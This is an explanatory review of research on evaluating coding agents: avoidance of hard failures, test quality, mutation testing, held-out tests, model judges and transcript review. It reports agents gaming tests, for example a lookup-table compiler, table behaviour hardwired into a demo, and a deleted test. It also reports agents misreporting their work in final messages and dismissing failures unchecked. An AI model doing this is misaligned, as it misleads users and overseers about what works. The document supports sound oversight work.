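Extra time can matter as much. Lyu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild a database tool, and it stopped after an hour with 81.7% of the hidden tests passing. In a four-hour run where it was told to continue whenever it stopped, it reached 91.1%. The first run counts as avoidance if Claude stopped with time left, because it could have done more of the work, but not if it ran out of budget.

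Luck is a problem because the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. When Lyu and colleagues repeated a run with nothing changed, the share of hidden tests passed differed by about 7 percentage points on average. An agent with a 30% chance of fixing a failure on each attempt will fail the first attempt 70% of the time, and a later success would look like evidence of avoidance. Running each assignment three times would give a rough idea of how often this happens.

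To tell which explanation is right, the team needs to run the same model on the same failures and change only the conditions. Comparing transcripts of solved and unsolved failures won't be enough. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) points out that the tasks an agent fails may just be harder than the ones it solves, and that different agents attempting the same task may differ in ability.

The two conditions that matter most here are whether the session is fresh and whether the agent gets one failure at a time or the original instructions for the whole project. Each of the four combinations should get the same total budget of 32 hours, based on two hours for each of the 16 valid failures. The table shows how many failures each combination would fix if a single explanation accounted for all six successes.

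| Session and instructions | Avoidance | Old context | Too little time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original session, original instructions | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Original session, one failure at a time | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fresh session, original instructions | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Fresh session, one failure at a time | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the original instructions, the agent may work on any of the 170 failures, so the team should count every baseline failure it fixes. The agent has an advantage because it can choose the easiest failures. If it still fixes fewer than the agents with assigned failures, the evidence that it is avoiding the work is stronger.

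Real results will be less clear-cut, and several explanations may each account for part of the difference. With 16 failures, six against none would be hard to explain by chance, but six against three could easily be chance.

### What failure under assignment shows

The ten unsolved failures are harder to interpret, because an agent can fail for reasons other than a lack of ability, such as the code it inherits. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the same tasks from two starting points: the original code and the code left by an earlier agent that had wrongly declared the task finished. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when agents started from the earlier agent's code.

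In most of the failed runs, the agent finished with exactly the same tests failing as at the start, although it passed most of those tests when it began from the original code. Li and colleagues didn't tell the agents that the earlier work had failed. An agent assigned a specific failing test knows that something is wrong, so the effect on it should be smaller. But by week 4, the example project contains a month of the first agent's changes, and some of them may make the remaining failures harder to fix.

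To check for this, the team could give the ten failures to the same model again, starting from the code as it was in week 0. If the agent now solves some of them, the later changes were part of the problem. The team could also repeat the assignment with four times the budget. If neither helps, the team can try a stronger model or an experienced developer. If either fixes a failure, that failure is fixable but probably beyond the original agent, at least under the conditions tried.

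Some of the ten may also be broken tests that the reviewers missed. Dan and colleagues found 39 suspect tasks only after capable agents had attempted them, because the flaws showed up when a test rejected a reasonable solution. The reviewers should therefore look again at each unsolved test alongside the agent's best attempt, especially if several attempts failed at the same check.

Loosening the test to see whether the attempt then passes is a less reliable check. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests that their models had flagged as too strict, 61% of 2,186 rejected solutions passed. But when they also loosened tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the rejected solutions passed, and many of those appeared to be wrong. So a person still has to decide whether the attempt does what the specification requires.

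## How can you tell whether the added tests are worth having?

An added test is worth having if it checks for the right result and would catch a plausible bug that the other tests miss. Passing doesn't show that it does either, because a test can pass without checking much. A team can learn more by running the added tests on deliberately broken versions of the program and comparing the tests' expected results with the specification.

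A test is weak if it would miss most bugs in the code it runs. Easy tests aren't necessarily weak, because they can still catch later breakage. Researchers have measured how strong agents' tests are, but none of those studies also tracks a list of hard failures, so they are evidence only about the added tests and not about whether agents leave hard failures unsolved.

### Why a passing test may add nothing

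Some tests repeat others. If the suite already checks that the parser reads `[1, 2]`, a test of `[3, 4]` will almost always give the same result.

Other tests assert almost nothing. An assertion is the line that compares the program's result with the expected one, and a test can run the whole parser and then assert only that it returned something. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that was supposed to generate a script for the Elvish command shell. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test that checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands. The test still passed when the researchers changed the program to produce a script for a different shell.

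A test can also replace the part that matters with a stand-in, called a mock. Mocks are often sensible, since a test of a payment form shouldn't charge a real card. But suppose a program uses the parser to read its settings, and a test replaces the parser with a mock that always returns the same list. That test will pass even if the real parser is broken.

Coding agents use mocks more often than other contributors do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined over 1.2 million commits (saved changes to a project) from 2025, including 48,563 by coding agents. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for non-agents. Among the commits that changed test files, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of those by non-agents.

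In repositories where agents were more active, the gap was smaller, at 36% to 28%. Hora and Robbes detected mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names that a commit added, so their figures measure how often agents use mocks, but not how often the real part would have been a better choice.

Finally, a test may record whatever the code does now. An agent can run the parser on an unusual input, copy the output into a test and call it the expected result. If the output was wrong, the test will fail when someone fixes the bug.

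### Does the test fail on the old code?

When an agent fixes a bug and adds a test for it, the test should fail on the code from before the fix and pass on the fixed code, like the fail-to-pass tests that SWE-bench uses. Checking this takes only two test runs. It catches a test that asserts nothing about the bug, because such a test usually passes on both versions.

*REAgent* (2026) counts a set of tests as correct if it reproduces the reported bug, passes once the benchmark's accepted fix is in place, and doesn't raise false alarms about existing behaviour. Language models often write tests that don't meet this standard. When a model was simply asked for tests, 12.97% were correct. The paper's own method, which revises the tests over several rounds, averaged between 23.44% and 46.41%.

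However, a test can fail on the old code for a trivial reason. If the agent adds a function called `depth`, a test that asserts only that `depth` returns something will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there. The check is also no use for tests of behaviour that already works. If the old code handles empty input correctly, a good test of that passes on both versions, so a team that required every added test to fail first would discard it.

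### Does the test reach new branches?

A branch is a path that code can take at a decision, such as either outcome of an `if`. An added test that takes a branch no older test took at least doesn't just repeat an older one. Coverage is a poor target, as the earlier comparison of dashboard measures showed, but it is a quick way to find tests to examine more closely.

The team should measure test coverage of the code that changed, since one change hardly affects overall coverage in a large project. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares pull requests written with and without agents, measures coverage of the changed code separately from coverage of the whole project.

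*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* isolates the effect of the agents' tests by running each project's suite with and without them. On average, the tests raised the share of new lines that the suite ran from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python, although a minority of pull requests accounted for the whole gain. New features gained the most, at 47 percentage points in Java and 13 in Python, while bug fixes gained 5 and 7.

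Error-handling code had the least coverage. Tests missed 86.0% of the lines that agents added inside error-handling blocks in Java and 81.0% in Python. The parser's nested-input test covers this kind of behaviour. These figures come only from merged pull requests in projects that the researchers could build and run, and the Java projects were smaller than usual.

Tests can run a piece of code and still miss many of its bugs because they don't check its results thoroughly. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the existing test suites of ten agent programs, concentrating on the code that processes a language model's output. In Kimi Code, one of the ten, the tests ran 92.8% of those lines but detected only 70.9% of the bugs the researchers planted in them. The study doesn't separate tests by who wrote them, so it is evidence about coverage in general, not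 about agents' tests in particular.

### Does the test detect planted bugs?

Mutation testing checks whether a program's tests detect bugs planted in it. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. The test suite detects (or "kills") a mutant if at least one test passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants detected.

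Suppose the parser has a function that finds how deeply the lists in a text are nested:

```
def depth(text):
    level = 0
    deepest = 0
    for ch in text:
        if ch == "[":
            level = level + 1
            deepest = max(deepest, level)
        elif ch == "]":
            level = level - 1
    return deepest
```

It has two tests. One checks that an empty input has depth 0, and the other checks that `[1, 2]` has depth 1. Together they run every line and take every branch, so coverage is 100%. The table shows what six mutants return for these inputs and for a third, more deeply nested one. Results in bold are wrong, so a test of that input would detect the mutant.

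| Planted bug | Empty input | `[1, 2]` | `[1, [2, [3], 4], [5], 6]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct program) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| `deepest` starts at 1 | **1** | 1 | 3 |
| An opening bracket sets `level` to 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| `deepest` is set to `level` each time | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| A closing bracket adds 1 to `level` | 0 | 1 | **6** |
| A closing bracket sets `level` to 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The function returns `level` | 0 | **0** | **0** |

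The two original tests detect two of the six mutants, for a mutation score of 33%. If an agent added forty more tests of single numbers and flat lists, the score would still be 33%. Adding the one nested test raises it to 83%. Catching the remaining mutant requires a test whose input reaches its greatest depth after an earlier list has closed, as in `[1, [2], [3, [4], 5], 6]`.

The empty-input test is the easiest one, but it's the only one that detects the first mutant. A team that deleted it as trivial would no longer catch that kind of bug.

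To judge a batch of added tests, it helps to ask how many of the mutants missed by the old suite they detect:

share of missed bugs caught = (detected with added tests − detected without) / (planted − detected without)

The forty flat tests score zero here, and the nested test scores (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 75%. In the five-week example, suppose the team plants 300 bugs in the week 4 program. The frozen tests detect 180, and the whole suite, with its 1,600 added tests, detects 204. The added tests therefore catch 24 of the 120 bugs that the frozen tests missed, or 20%. If 15 of the added tests catch all 24, the other 1,585 contribute nothing by this measure, though some of them might catch bugs that nobody planted.

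The tests that still fail can't detect new bugs either. The nested-input test fails on the original program, so its failure on a mutant wouldn't reveal a new bug. Fixing the parser would therefore also let the team use that test to catch later mistakes.

Some mutants can't be detected because they behave exactly like the original. Changing `elif` to `if` in `depth` has no effect, since a character can't be both an opening and a closing bracket. A score below 100% doesn't always mean the tests are at fault. Mutation testing is also slow, because the suite has to run on every mutant. If one run takes two minutes, 300 mutants take ten hours on a single machine, so a team may prefer to run the suite on only a sample of them.

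More seriously, mutation testing assumes that the current program is correct. Suppose the format also allows quoted text, so that the list `["["]` contains one item, a bracket in quotation marks. Its depth should be 1, but `depth` counts the quoted bracket and returns 2. If an agent copies this output into a test as the expected result, the test passes. It also detects the mutant in which an opening bracket sets `level` to 1, so the mutation score rises from 33% to 50%. But the test checks for the wrong depth, so it will fail when someone fixes the bug.

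### Does the test follow from the specification?

For this check, someone has to find the sentence in the specification that requires the test's expected result. A reviewer who knew that quoted brackets are ordinary text would reject the test above. If the specification doesn't cover the case, the test may still help the team notice changes, but they should record that it describes current behaviour, not a requirement.

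The check is more reliable when the expected results come from an independent source, such as an older program that does the same job or a reviewer who works out the answer before seeing the output. But a test can follow from the specification and still detect few bugs. For example, the test of `[1, 2]` is correct, yet it missed five of the six mutants.

### TestSuiteBench

TestSuiteBench, from October 2026, shows how often agents write tests that are correct but weak. Egashira and colleagues took 165 open-source command-line programs, such as file compressors and search tools. For each program, they prepared a detailed specification, a reference test suite and an average of 74 planted bugs. Each bug breaks a single requirement, and 73% of the bugs are each detected by exactly one reference test.

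Each agent received only the specification and had up to six hours to write a test suite. The researchers told it that mutation testing would follow and asked for at least one meaningful test of each documented behaviour. They then discarded tests that failed on the correct program and counted the bugs that the rest detected. The reference suite detects every bug, so a perfect score was possible.

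In a separate task, the same agents wrote the program itself from the same specification. The last column of the table shows how many reference tests those programs passed.

| Model | Planted bugs detected | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
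| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

On average, 88% of the tests were valid, but the best agent's suites detected about 55% of the planted bugs, and four of the six agents detected less than 40%. A team that checked only whether the tests were correct would have seen little sign that they missed so many bugs.

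The stronger agents could write mostly correct programs from the specification, so misunderstanding it doesn't explain the low scores. Uncertainty about the right answers doesn't explain them either. When the researchers gave Sol the correct program to run, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of bugs detected rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain, which probably hurt its score. But Opus wrote nearly as many as the reference suites and still missed almost half the bugs. The agents' tests often left out combinations of inputs. For example, one search command was supposed to accept several files, and a planted bug made it ignore the second. Opus tested the command with two files and caught the bug, while Sol used only one file and missed it.

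The 55% isn't an estimate of how many real bugs an agent's tests would catch. Egashira and colleagues chose bugs that few reference tests detect, which are presumably harder to find than typical ones. But their specifications were unusually thorough. On 30 of the programs, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it worked from the developers' own documentation instead. The researchers also acknowledge that planted bugs may not resemble real ones.

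### Agents as test-suite auditors

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) reported much better results. The study used 41 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and 63 faulty solutions written by language models, all of which had passed the sample tests published with the problems. With 50 test inputs per problem, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 exposed 95.2% of the faulty solutions, compared with 80.9% for the strongest of five other methods. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.8 to 33.1 percentage points, so it is fairly clear that the agent did better but uncertain by how much.

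The two studies gave agents quite different tasks.

| | TestSuiteBench | Auditor study |
|---|---|---|
| Program to test | A whole application, typically about 7,000 lines | A solution to one contest problem |
| What the agent received | A specification | The problem and one trusted solution |
| What the agent wrote | Complete tests with expected results | Inputs only |
| Number of tests | Up to the agent | A target of 50 to fill |
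| Bugs counted | Every planted bug | Bugs that at least one of the compared methods found |

Trusted solutions supplied the expected outputs, so the auditors only had to choose good inputs. They couldn't write a weak assertion or record a wrong answer as correct. They were also asked for 50 different inputs covering many kinds of failure, whereas the agents in TestSuiteBench could stop whenever their suite seemed complete. Both groups were told that the aim was to catch faulty programs, so that instruction can't explain the difference.

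Running code while writing the tests seems to help too. On a subset of 19 problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro's tests exposed 90.3% of the faulty programs when it worked as an agent and 66.5% when it had to answer in a single response without tools.

The way each study counted bugs may matter as much as the task. The auditors' pool leaves out faulty programs that every method missed, so the 0.952 can only be used to rank the methods. TestSuiteBench does count bugs that no agent detected. The suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini together detected 7,134 of its 12,130 planted bugs. Opus alone detected 6,584, which is 54% of all the planted bugs but 92% of those that at least one of the three detected.

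So if TestSuiteBench had counted bugs as the auditor study did, Opus would have looked nearly as good as the auditors. The comparison is rough because the 7,134 bugs include some that only Opus detected, while other methods had also exposed every program in the auditors' pool. Nobody has varied the task, the instructions and the counting separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

Xie and colleagues also tested 20,375 solutions that another contest site, AtCoder, had accepted as correct. One agent's tests exposed 589 of them as faulty. But the official suites detected slightly more of the solutions already known to be faulty, at 93.6% compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the five agents' suites.

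Some of the inputs that showed accepted solutions to be wrong were very simple. One solution returned 3 for the input `3`, when the right answer was 2. A correct program would pass a test of that input immediately, so the test is easy by the definition used here, but it caught a bug that the official suite had missed.

### Do the tests help the agent fix bugs?

Tests can also be worth writing if they help the agent with its current task. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* examined this by changing four agents' instructions to encourage or discourage new tests. The share of bugs the agents fixed didn't change significantly. Discouraging tests made the work considerably cheaper and only modestly reduced the number of fixes.

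Many of these tests weren't designed to fail when the code gives a wrong result. In the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved and wrote tests for, its test files contained an average of 25 print statements and about 5 assertions. Printing a value can help an agent understand the code, but it doesn't check whether the value is right. If someone left such a file in the project's test suite, much of it would pass unless the program crashed.

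*REAgent*, by contrast, reports that even imperfect tests can substantially improve an agent's results. Both findings could be right, because *REAgent* relies on generated tests to guide the repair, while the agents in the other study wrote tests as they saw fit.

Both papers evaluate tests only by whether the agent fixes the bug it's working on, not by whether the tests catch later mistakes.

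## What do held-out tests and reviews of the agent's work add?

Held-out tests show whether a program works on cases the agent couldn't see while working. Reviews can catch things that test results don't record, such as an agent giving up on a hard failure after ten minutes. The studies below are evidence about how well each method works on closely related problems. None was designed to detect an agent adding easy tests while old failures stay open.

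### The gap between visible and held-out pass rates

With a frozen test set, tests the agent adds don't count as progress. But the agent can usually read the frozen tests, so it could hardcode the answer to the parser's nested-input test. A held-out test with a different broken input, such as `[[7], [8, [9, [0`, would expose this because the hardcoded answer would be wrong.

The usual measure is a simple difference:

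gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Suppose the team in the five-week example writes 100 held-out tests from the specification before the agent starts, and never shows the agent the tests or their results.

| Week | All visible tests | Frozen tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 88.7% | 83.0% | 64.0% | 24.7 points |
| 4 | 93.5% | 83.0% | 64.0% | 29.5 points |

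The 20-point gap at the start isn't alarming, since the held-out tests may just be harder. The change over time is more informative. After week 2, the gap widens by almost five points while the frozen and held-out rates stay flat, so the added tests account for all of the increase. If the frozen rate had risen to 95% while the held-out rate stayed at 64%, narrow patches or hardcoded answers would be the likelier explanation.

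Somebody has to write the held-out tests and keep them secret, which is hard. Once a developer pastes a held-out failure into the agent's instructions, that test is no longer held out. The tests also cover only the behaviour their author thought of.

### SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench around this gap. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping the results and filtering the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification already requires the features to work together, and a reference program passes both sets of tests, so the held-out tests add no new requirements.

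Almost all the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely, and weaker models did worse. The gap between visible and held-out scores also grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so size is a poor guide to the gap on any single task.

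One suggested reason the gap grows is that the number of possible feature interactions increases faster than the number of tests. The short tasks averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, and the long ones averaged 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests. That is about one test for every 100 lines in the short tasks and one for every 840 in the long ones, so having fewer tests per line may explain as much of the trend as size does.

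The lookup-table compiler mentioned earlier had one of the largest gaps, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run selected versions by their visible score, so it kept the lookup table. A team relying on its dashboard would have done the same.

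Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a test combined them. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, although they say this kind of failure isn't deliberate. Some of the gap may also come from the agents' inability to solve the task. It's safer to treat the gap as a measure of how much the visible score overstates how well the code works, whatever the cause.

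When combined tests were added to the visible suite, the gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once it had tests for it. That result is fragile, because the task has only 11 held-out tests and each is worth 9 points. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks.

Close human supervision doesn't remove the gap between visible and held-out results either. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler of 186,000 lines under continuous supervision, using a large public test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The public suite contained only valid programs, so it never tested whether the compiler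 rejected invalid ones. The parser's nested-input test also checks how bad input is handled, and a suite full of easy tests is likely to leave out such cases too.

### A near-perfect score without the requested library

Hidden tests can still mislead if the agent can run them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to take an interactive table from one web framework and rebuild it for another as a library, which is code that other programs can call. They told the agents explicitly that the result should be reusable and not a one-off demo.

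The researchers used 222 tests and two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Each model did the task three times under each of three conditions. The agents never saw the tests' code, but in two of the conditions they could run the tests and see which failed. Afterwards, the researchers checked whether four important parts of the library, such as sorting and row selection, existed and were in use.

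| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with a missing or unused part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Could run them, with a warning that they weren't the goal | 6 | 161 to 222 | 2 |
| Could run them, without the warning | 6 | 221 or 222 | 5 |

The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never used them. The other 11 runs with access scored 221 or 222, and in 7 of those at least one of the four parts was missing or unused.

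The agent could score highly without a working library because the tests ran on a small demo application that it had built. The demo was needed because a table has to appear on a page before it can be tested. In the seven runs, the agent wrote some of the table's behaviour directly into the demo. The tests passed, but a developer who installed the library would have found those parts missing or unconnected to anything the tests had checked.

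Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing parts of the library with code that does nothing and running the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so they weren't testing the library. In a Claude run where the demo did use the library, the same change broke 12 of the 29. This check resembles planting a bug to measure a mutation score, but it disables a whole component at once. A team could use it with little effort on any component an agent claims to have finished.

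In the most extreme run, the agent produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. It nevertheless said in its final message that it had built the reusable parts, including sorting, selection and resizing. Someone who read only that message and the test score would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

The experiment is also a small piece of evidence against the idea that a visible score always leads agents to write more tests. The three Claude runs without access each produced 10 or 11 test files, while the six with access produced none. However, the agents' own tests didn't count towards the score in this experiment, whereas they would on a dashboard that shows the pass rate of the whole suite.

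The study covered 18 runs, one task and two models, so it can't show how common these outcomes are, and Ma and colleagues leave that question open. The two conditions with access also differed in more than the warning, so the rise from two runs to five may have other causes. But a few runs are enough to show that an agent can get a perfect score while the product is missing.

### What an agent's own passing tests predict

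Held-out tests are less necessary if an agent's own tests are a good guide to whether its code works. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *FEATUREARC* with ten agents on 73 tasks. In each task, the agent develops one software feature over 2 to 10 stages. It gets the specification for one stage at a time and builds on its own earlier code. Hidden tests check every stage, but the agent never learns the results.

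In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test run passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. The figure was 24.5% among stages that followed a failed one. The right-hand column of the table gives these results beside the rates for all stages.

| | All stages that passed the hidden tests | Stages that passed them when the agent's own tests had passed |
|---|---|---|
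| Overall | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a passed stage | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In every row, knowing that the agent's own tests passed raises the estimated chance of success by only one or two percentage points. The previous stage's result on the hidden tests is far more informative, but a team has that result only if it runs held-out tests. The 24.5% is low mainly because few stages recover from an earlier failure, whether or not the agent's own tests pass.

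Part of the reason is that agents rarely went back to check earlier work. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of them. Wider testing helped only somewhat. When the agent's checks covered every requirement, 45% of stages still failed the hidden tests.

The agents' reactions to their own failing tests are closer to the pattern in question. The agent's last test run failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of those (87.5%) the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or existed before it started. It had run the same test on the starting code to check this in only 23 cases. Many of the unchecked claims may have been right, because 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests.

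In the five-week example, though, a reviewer shouldn't accept "it was failing before" as a reason to leave a failure open. That is true of every baseline failure, and the team asked the agent to fix those failures.

The agents worked with no outside feedback between stages, so the results are little evidence about projects where a person checks each stage. Wang and colleagues also didn't record whether the failing tests that agents dismissed were hard ones.

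### A model as judge

A team that can't read everything an agent produces may ask another language model to review the work. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared a language-model judge with held-out tests. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. For each problem, they held out a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten. The judge read the problem and the finished code, then classified the solution as legitimate, as reward hacking, or as a shortcut that works only for some inputs.

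On problems with clear and correct tests, a GPT-5 judge caught every known case of reward hacking and raised one false alarm. The held-out tests added little. Of the fourteen solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three Claude Code solutions took a shortcut and still passed every test, including the held-out ones.

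This seems to contradict SpecBench, where held-out tests revealed large gaps. The results differ mostly because the researchers chose their tests differently. Gabor and colleagues drew the visible and held-out tests from the same pool, so a shortcut that passed the visible tests often passed the held-out ones too. SpecBench's held-out tests use the program differently from its visible tests. If a team holds out a random third of a suite of mostly easy tests, the held-out tests will be mostly easy too.

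The judge's task was also easier than it would have been in SpecBench, because contest solutions are short, while SpecBench programs can run to tens of thousands of lines. Gabor and colleagues expect reward hacking to be harder to detect in large projects, and note that the model judges in ImpossibleBench did much worse on realistic multi-file tasks than on contest problems.

The judge's good result rests on only 12 confirmed cases. The researchers also inspected few solutions that no method had flagged, so the judge could have missed other cases. On the nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, the judge missed two cases because it couldn't see the tests the agent had been trying to satisfy. A team should give its judge the tests as well as the code.

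A judge that looks for cheating won't flag easy tests that are valid. To detect that an agent is adding them while leaving hard failures unsolved, the team has to ask the judge other questions, such as which baseline failures the agent attempted and what happened to each one.

### What maintainers reject

In March 2026, METR published a study of how human reviewers judge code that passes its tests. Four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on three well-known open-source projects and weren't told who or what had written each patch. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most had passed the benchmark's tests.

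Reviewers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR used that as the baseline:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which tests don't usually check. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem.

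An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues it attempted, but none of the patches METR's staff reviewed by hand was ready to merge. Human solutions to these tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a rejected patch. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce acceptable work. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

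METR's study doesn't show whether maintainers would object to forty trivial tests. Nobody had asked the agents to write tests, so METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a patch came with proper ones. The 68% baseline also means that reviewers rejected almost a third of patches that a project had once accepted. A single reviewer's verdict is therefore noisy, and getting a second opinion on important cases takes more expert time.

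### What the final report leaves out

Many users never look at the code and rely on the agent's final message. Zhang, working at Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for analysing AI agents, measured how often these messages misrepresent success. Severe cases occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 coding sessions from a public collection, which is the source of the 2% figure mentioned earlier, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. The study doesn't establish why the rates differ so much, and a team can't assume that either applies to its own work.

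In the severe case described earlier, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert. It noted the deletion in its reasoning just before the final message but didn't mention it in the message. The user had only that message, but a reviewer with the transcript could have found the deletion in a minute.

Inaccurate reports are a much larger share of the problems developers complain about. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early. That share grew over time, even though the overall rate of episodes fell.

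The 22.58% and 1.8% figures don't conflict, because the first is a share of complaints and the second is a share of sessions. Developers can't complain about a false report they never noticed, so Tang and colleagues probably missed the most convincing ones. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because they drew partly on the same public collection. Neither counted reports that left out an old, hard failure, but OverclaimBench found that agents whose review was incomplete said so only about a fifth of the time.

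### Reading a transcript for dropped failures

A transcript records an agent's reasoning, commands, edits and messages. To look for this pattern, a reviewer should follow individual failures through it. Suppose an agent has two hours to work on the parser, and its transcript contains these events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent runs the test suite and gets a list of 170 failures |
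| 0:04 | It opens the nested-input test and the parser |
| 0:12 | It adds a patch that closes missing brackets, and the test still fails |
| 0:20 | It undoes the patch |
| 0:22 | It starts writing tests of flat lists |
| 1:10 | All 40 new tests pass |
| 1:12 | It reports that it has added 40 parser tests and that all of them pass |

The agent spent 18 minutes on the hard failure and 48 on easy tests, and stopped with 48 minutes left. Everything in its report is true, but a user who read it wouldn't learn that the parser still can't handle nested input.

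The same questions apply to any open failure. None of the warning signs is conclusive, and each has at least one innocent explanation.

| What to check | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent open the failing test and the relevant code? | It never did | It was working on another failure with the same cause |
| What happened after a failed attempt? | It dropped the failure and began adding easy tests | It found that the test contradicts the specification |
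| How much time did the failure get? | A few minutes, with most of the budget unused | The next step needed a decision from a person |
| What reason did it give for stopping? | It called the failure unrelated without checking | An earlier session had already checked |
| Does the final report name what still fails? | It mentions only the new passing tests | It links to a complete list of failures |

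The final report is the quickest of these to check. Zhang counted a caveat only if the agent named the specific gap, so "Some tests still fail" wouldn't be enough. In a useful report, the agent would say that the nested-input test still fails, that closing the missing brackets didn't work, and that the parser probably needs to track its nesting depth. It would also give the number of other baseline failures still open. The reviewer should compare that number with a fresh run of the saved tests, because Ma and colleagues found final reports in which agents described code they hadn't written.

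The time an agent spends on each failure is harder to measure, because the agent may wait ten minutes for a slow test run or make one edit meant to fix five failures. Counting the commands and edits related to each failure, as well as the minutes, gives a fairer measure of effort. Assigning the failure to a fresh agent is still the stronger test of avoidance.

Reading every transcript while looking for 170 failures would be tedious. A script can search for the name of each failing test and list when the agent opened the test, ran it and last changed the related code. The reviewer can then read only the parts around failures that the agent opened and then abandoned, plus a sample of those it never opened.

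A language model can do some of this reading, but its findings need checking. Tang and colleagues had a model extract 29,896 possible episodes from their sessions. A second pass rejected 46% of them because the conversation didn't support the claim. People then checked a sample of the rest and agreed with 93% of those they checked. In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues used a majority vote of three models to decide whether an agent had noticed an earlier failure, and a human reviewer agreed in 56 of 60 cases.

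To make long sessions fit, Tang and colleagues cut the middle out of the agents' longest turns. This did little harm to their study, which depended on what developers wrote. In the parser session, the same cut could remove everything from 0:12 to 0:22, leaving a transcript in which the agent opens the nested-input test and later reports 40 passing tests. A team that has to shorten its transcripts should keep every test run and edit, and cut the long file listings instead.

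## How can the work be set up so that hard failures get attempted?

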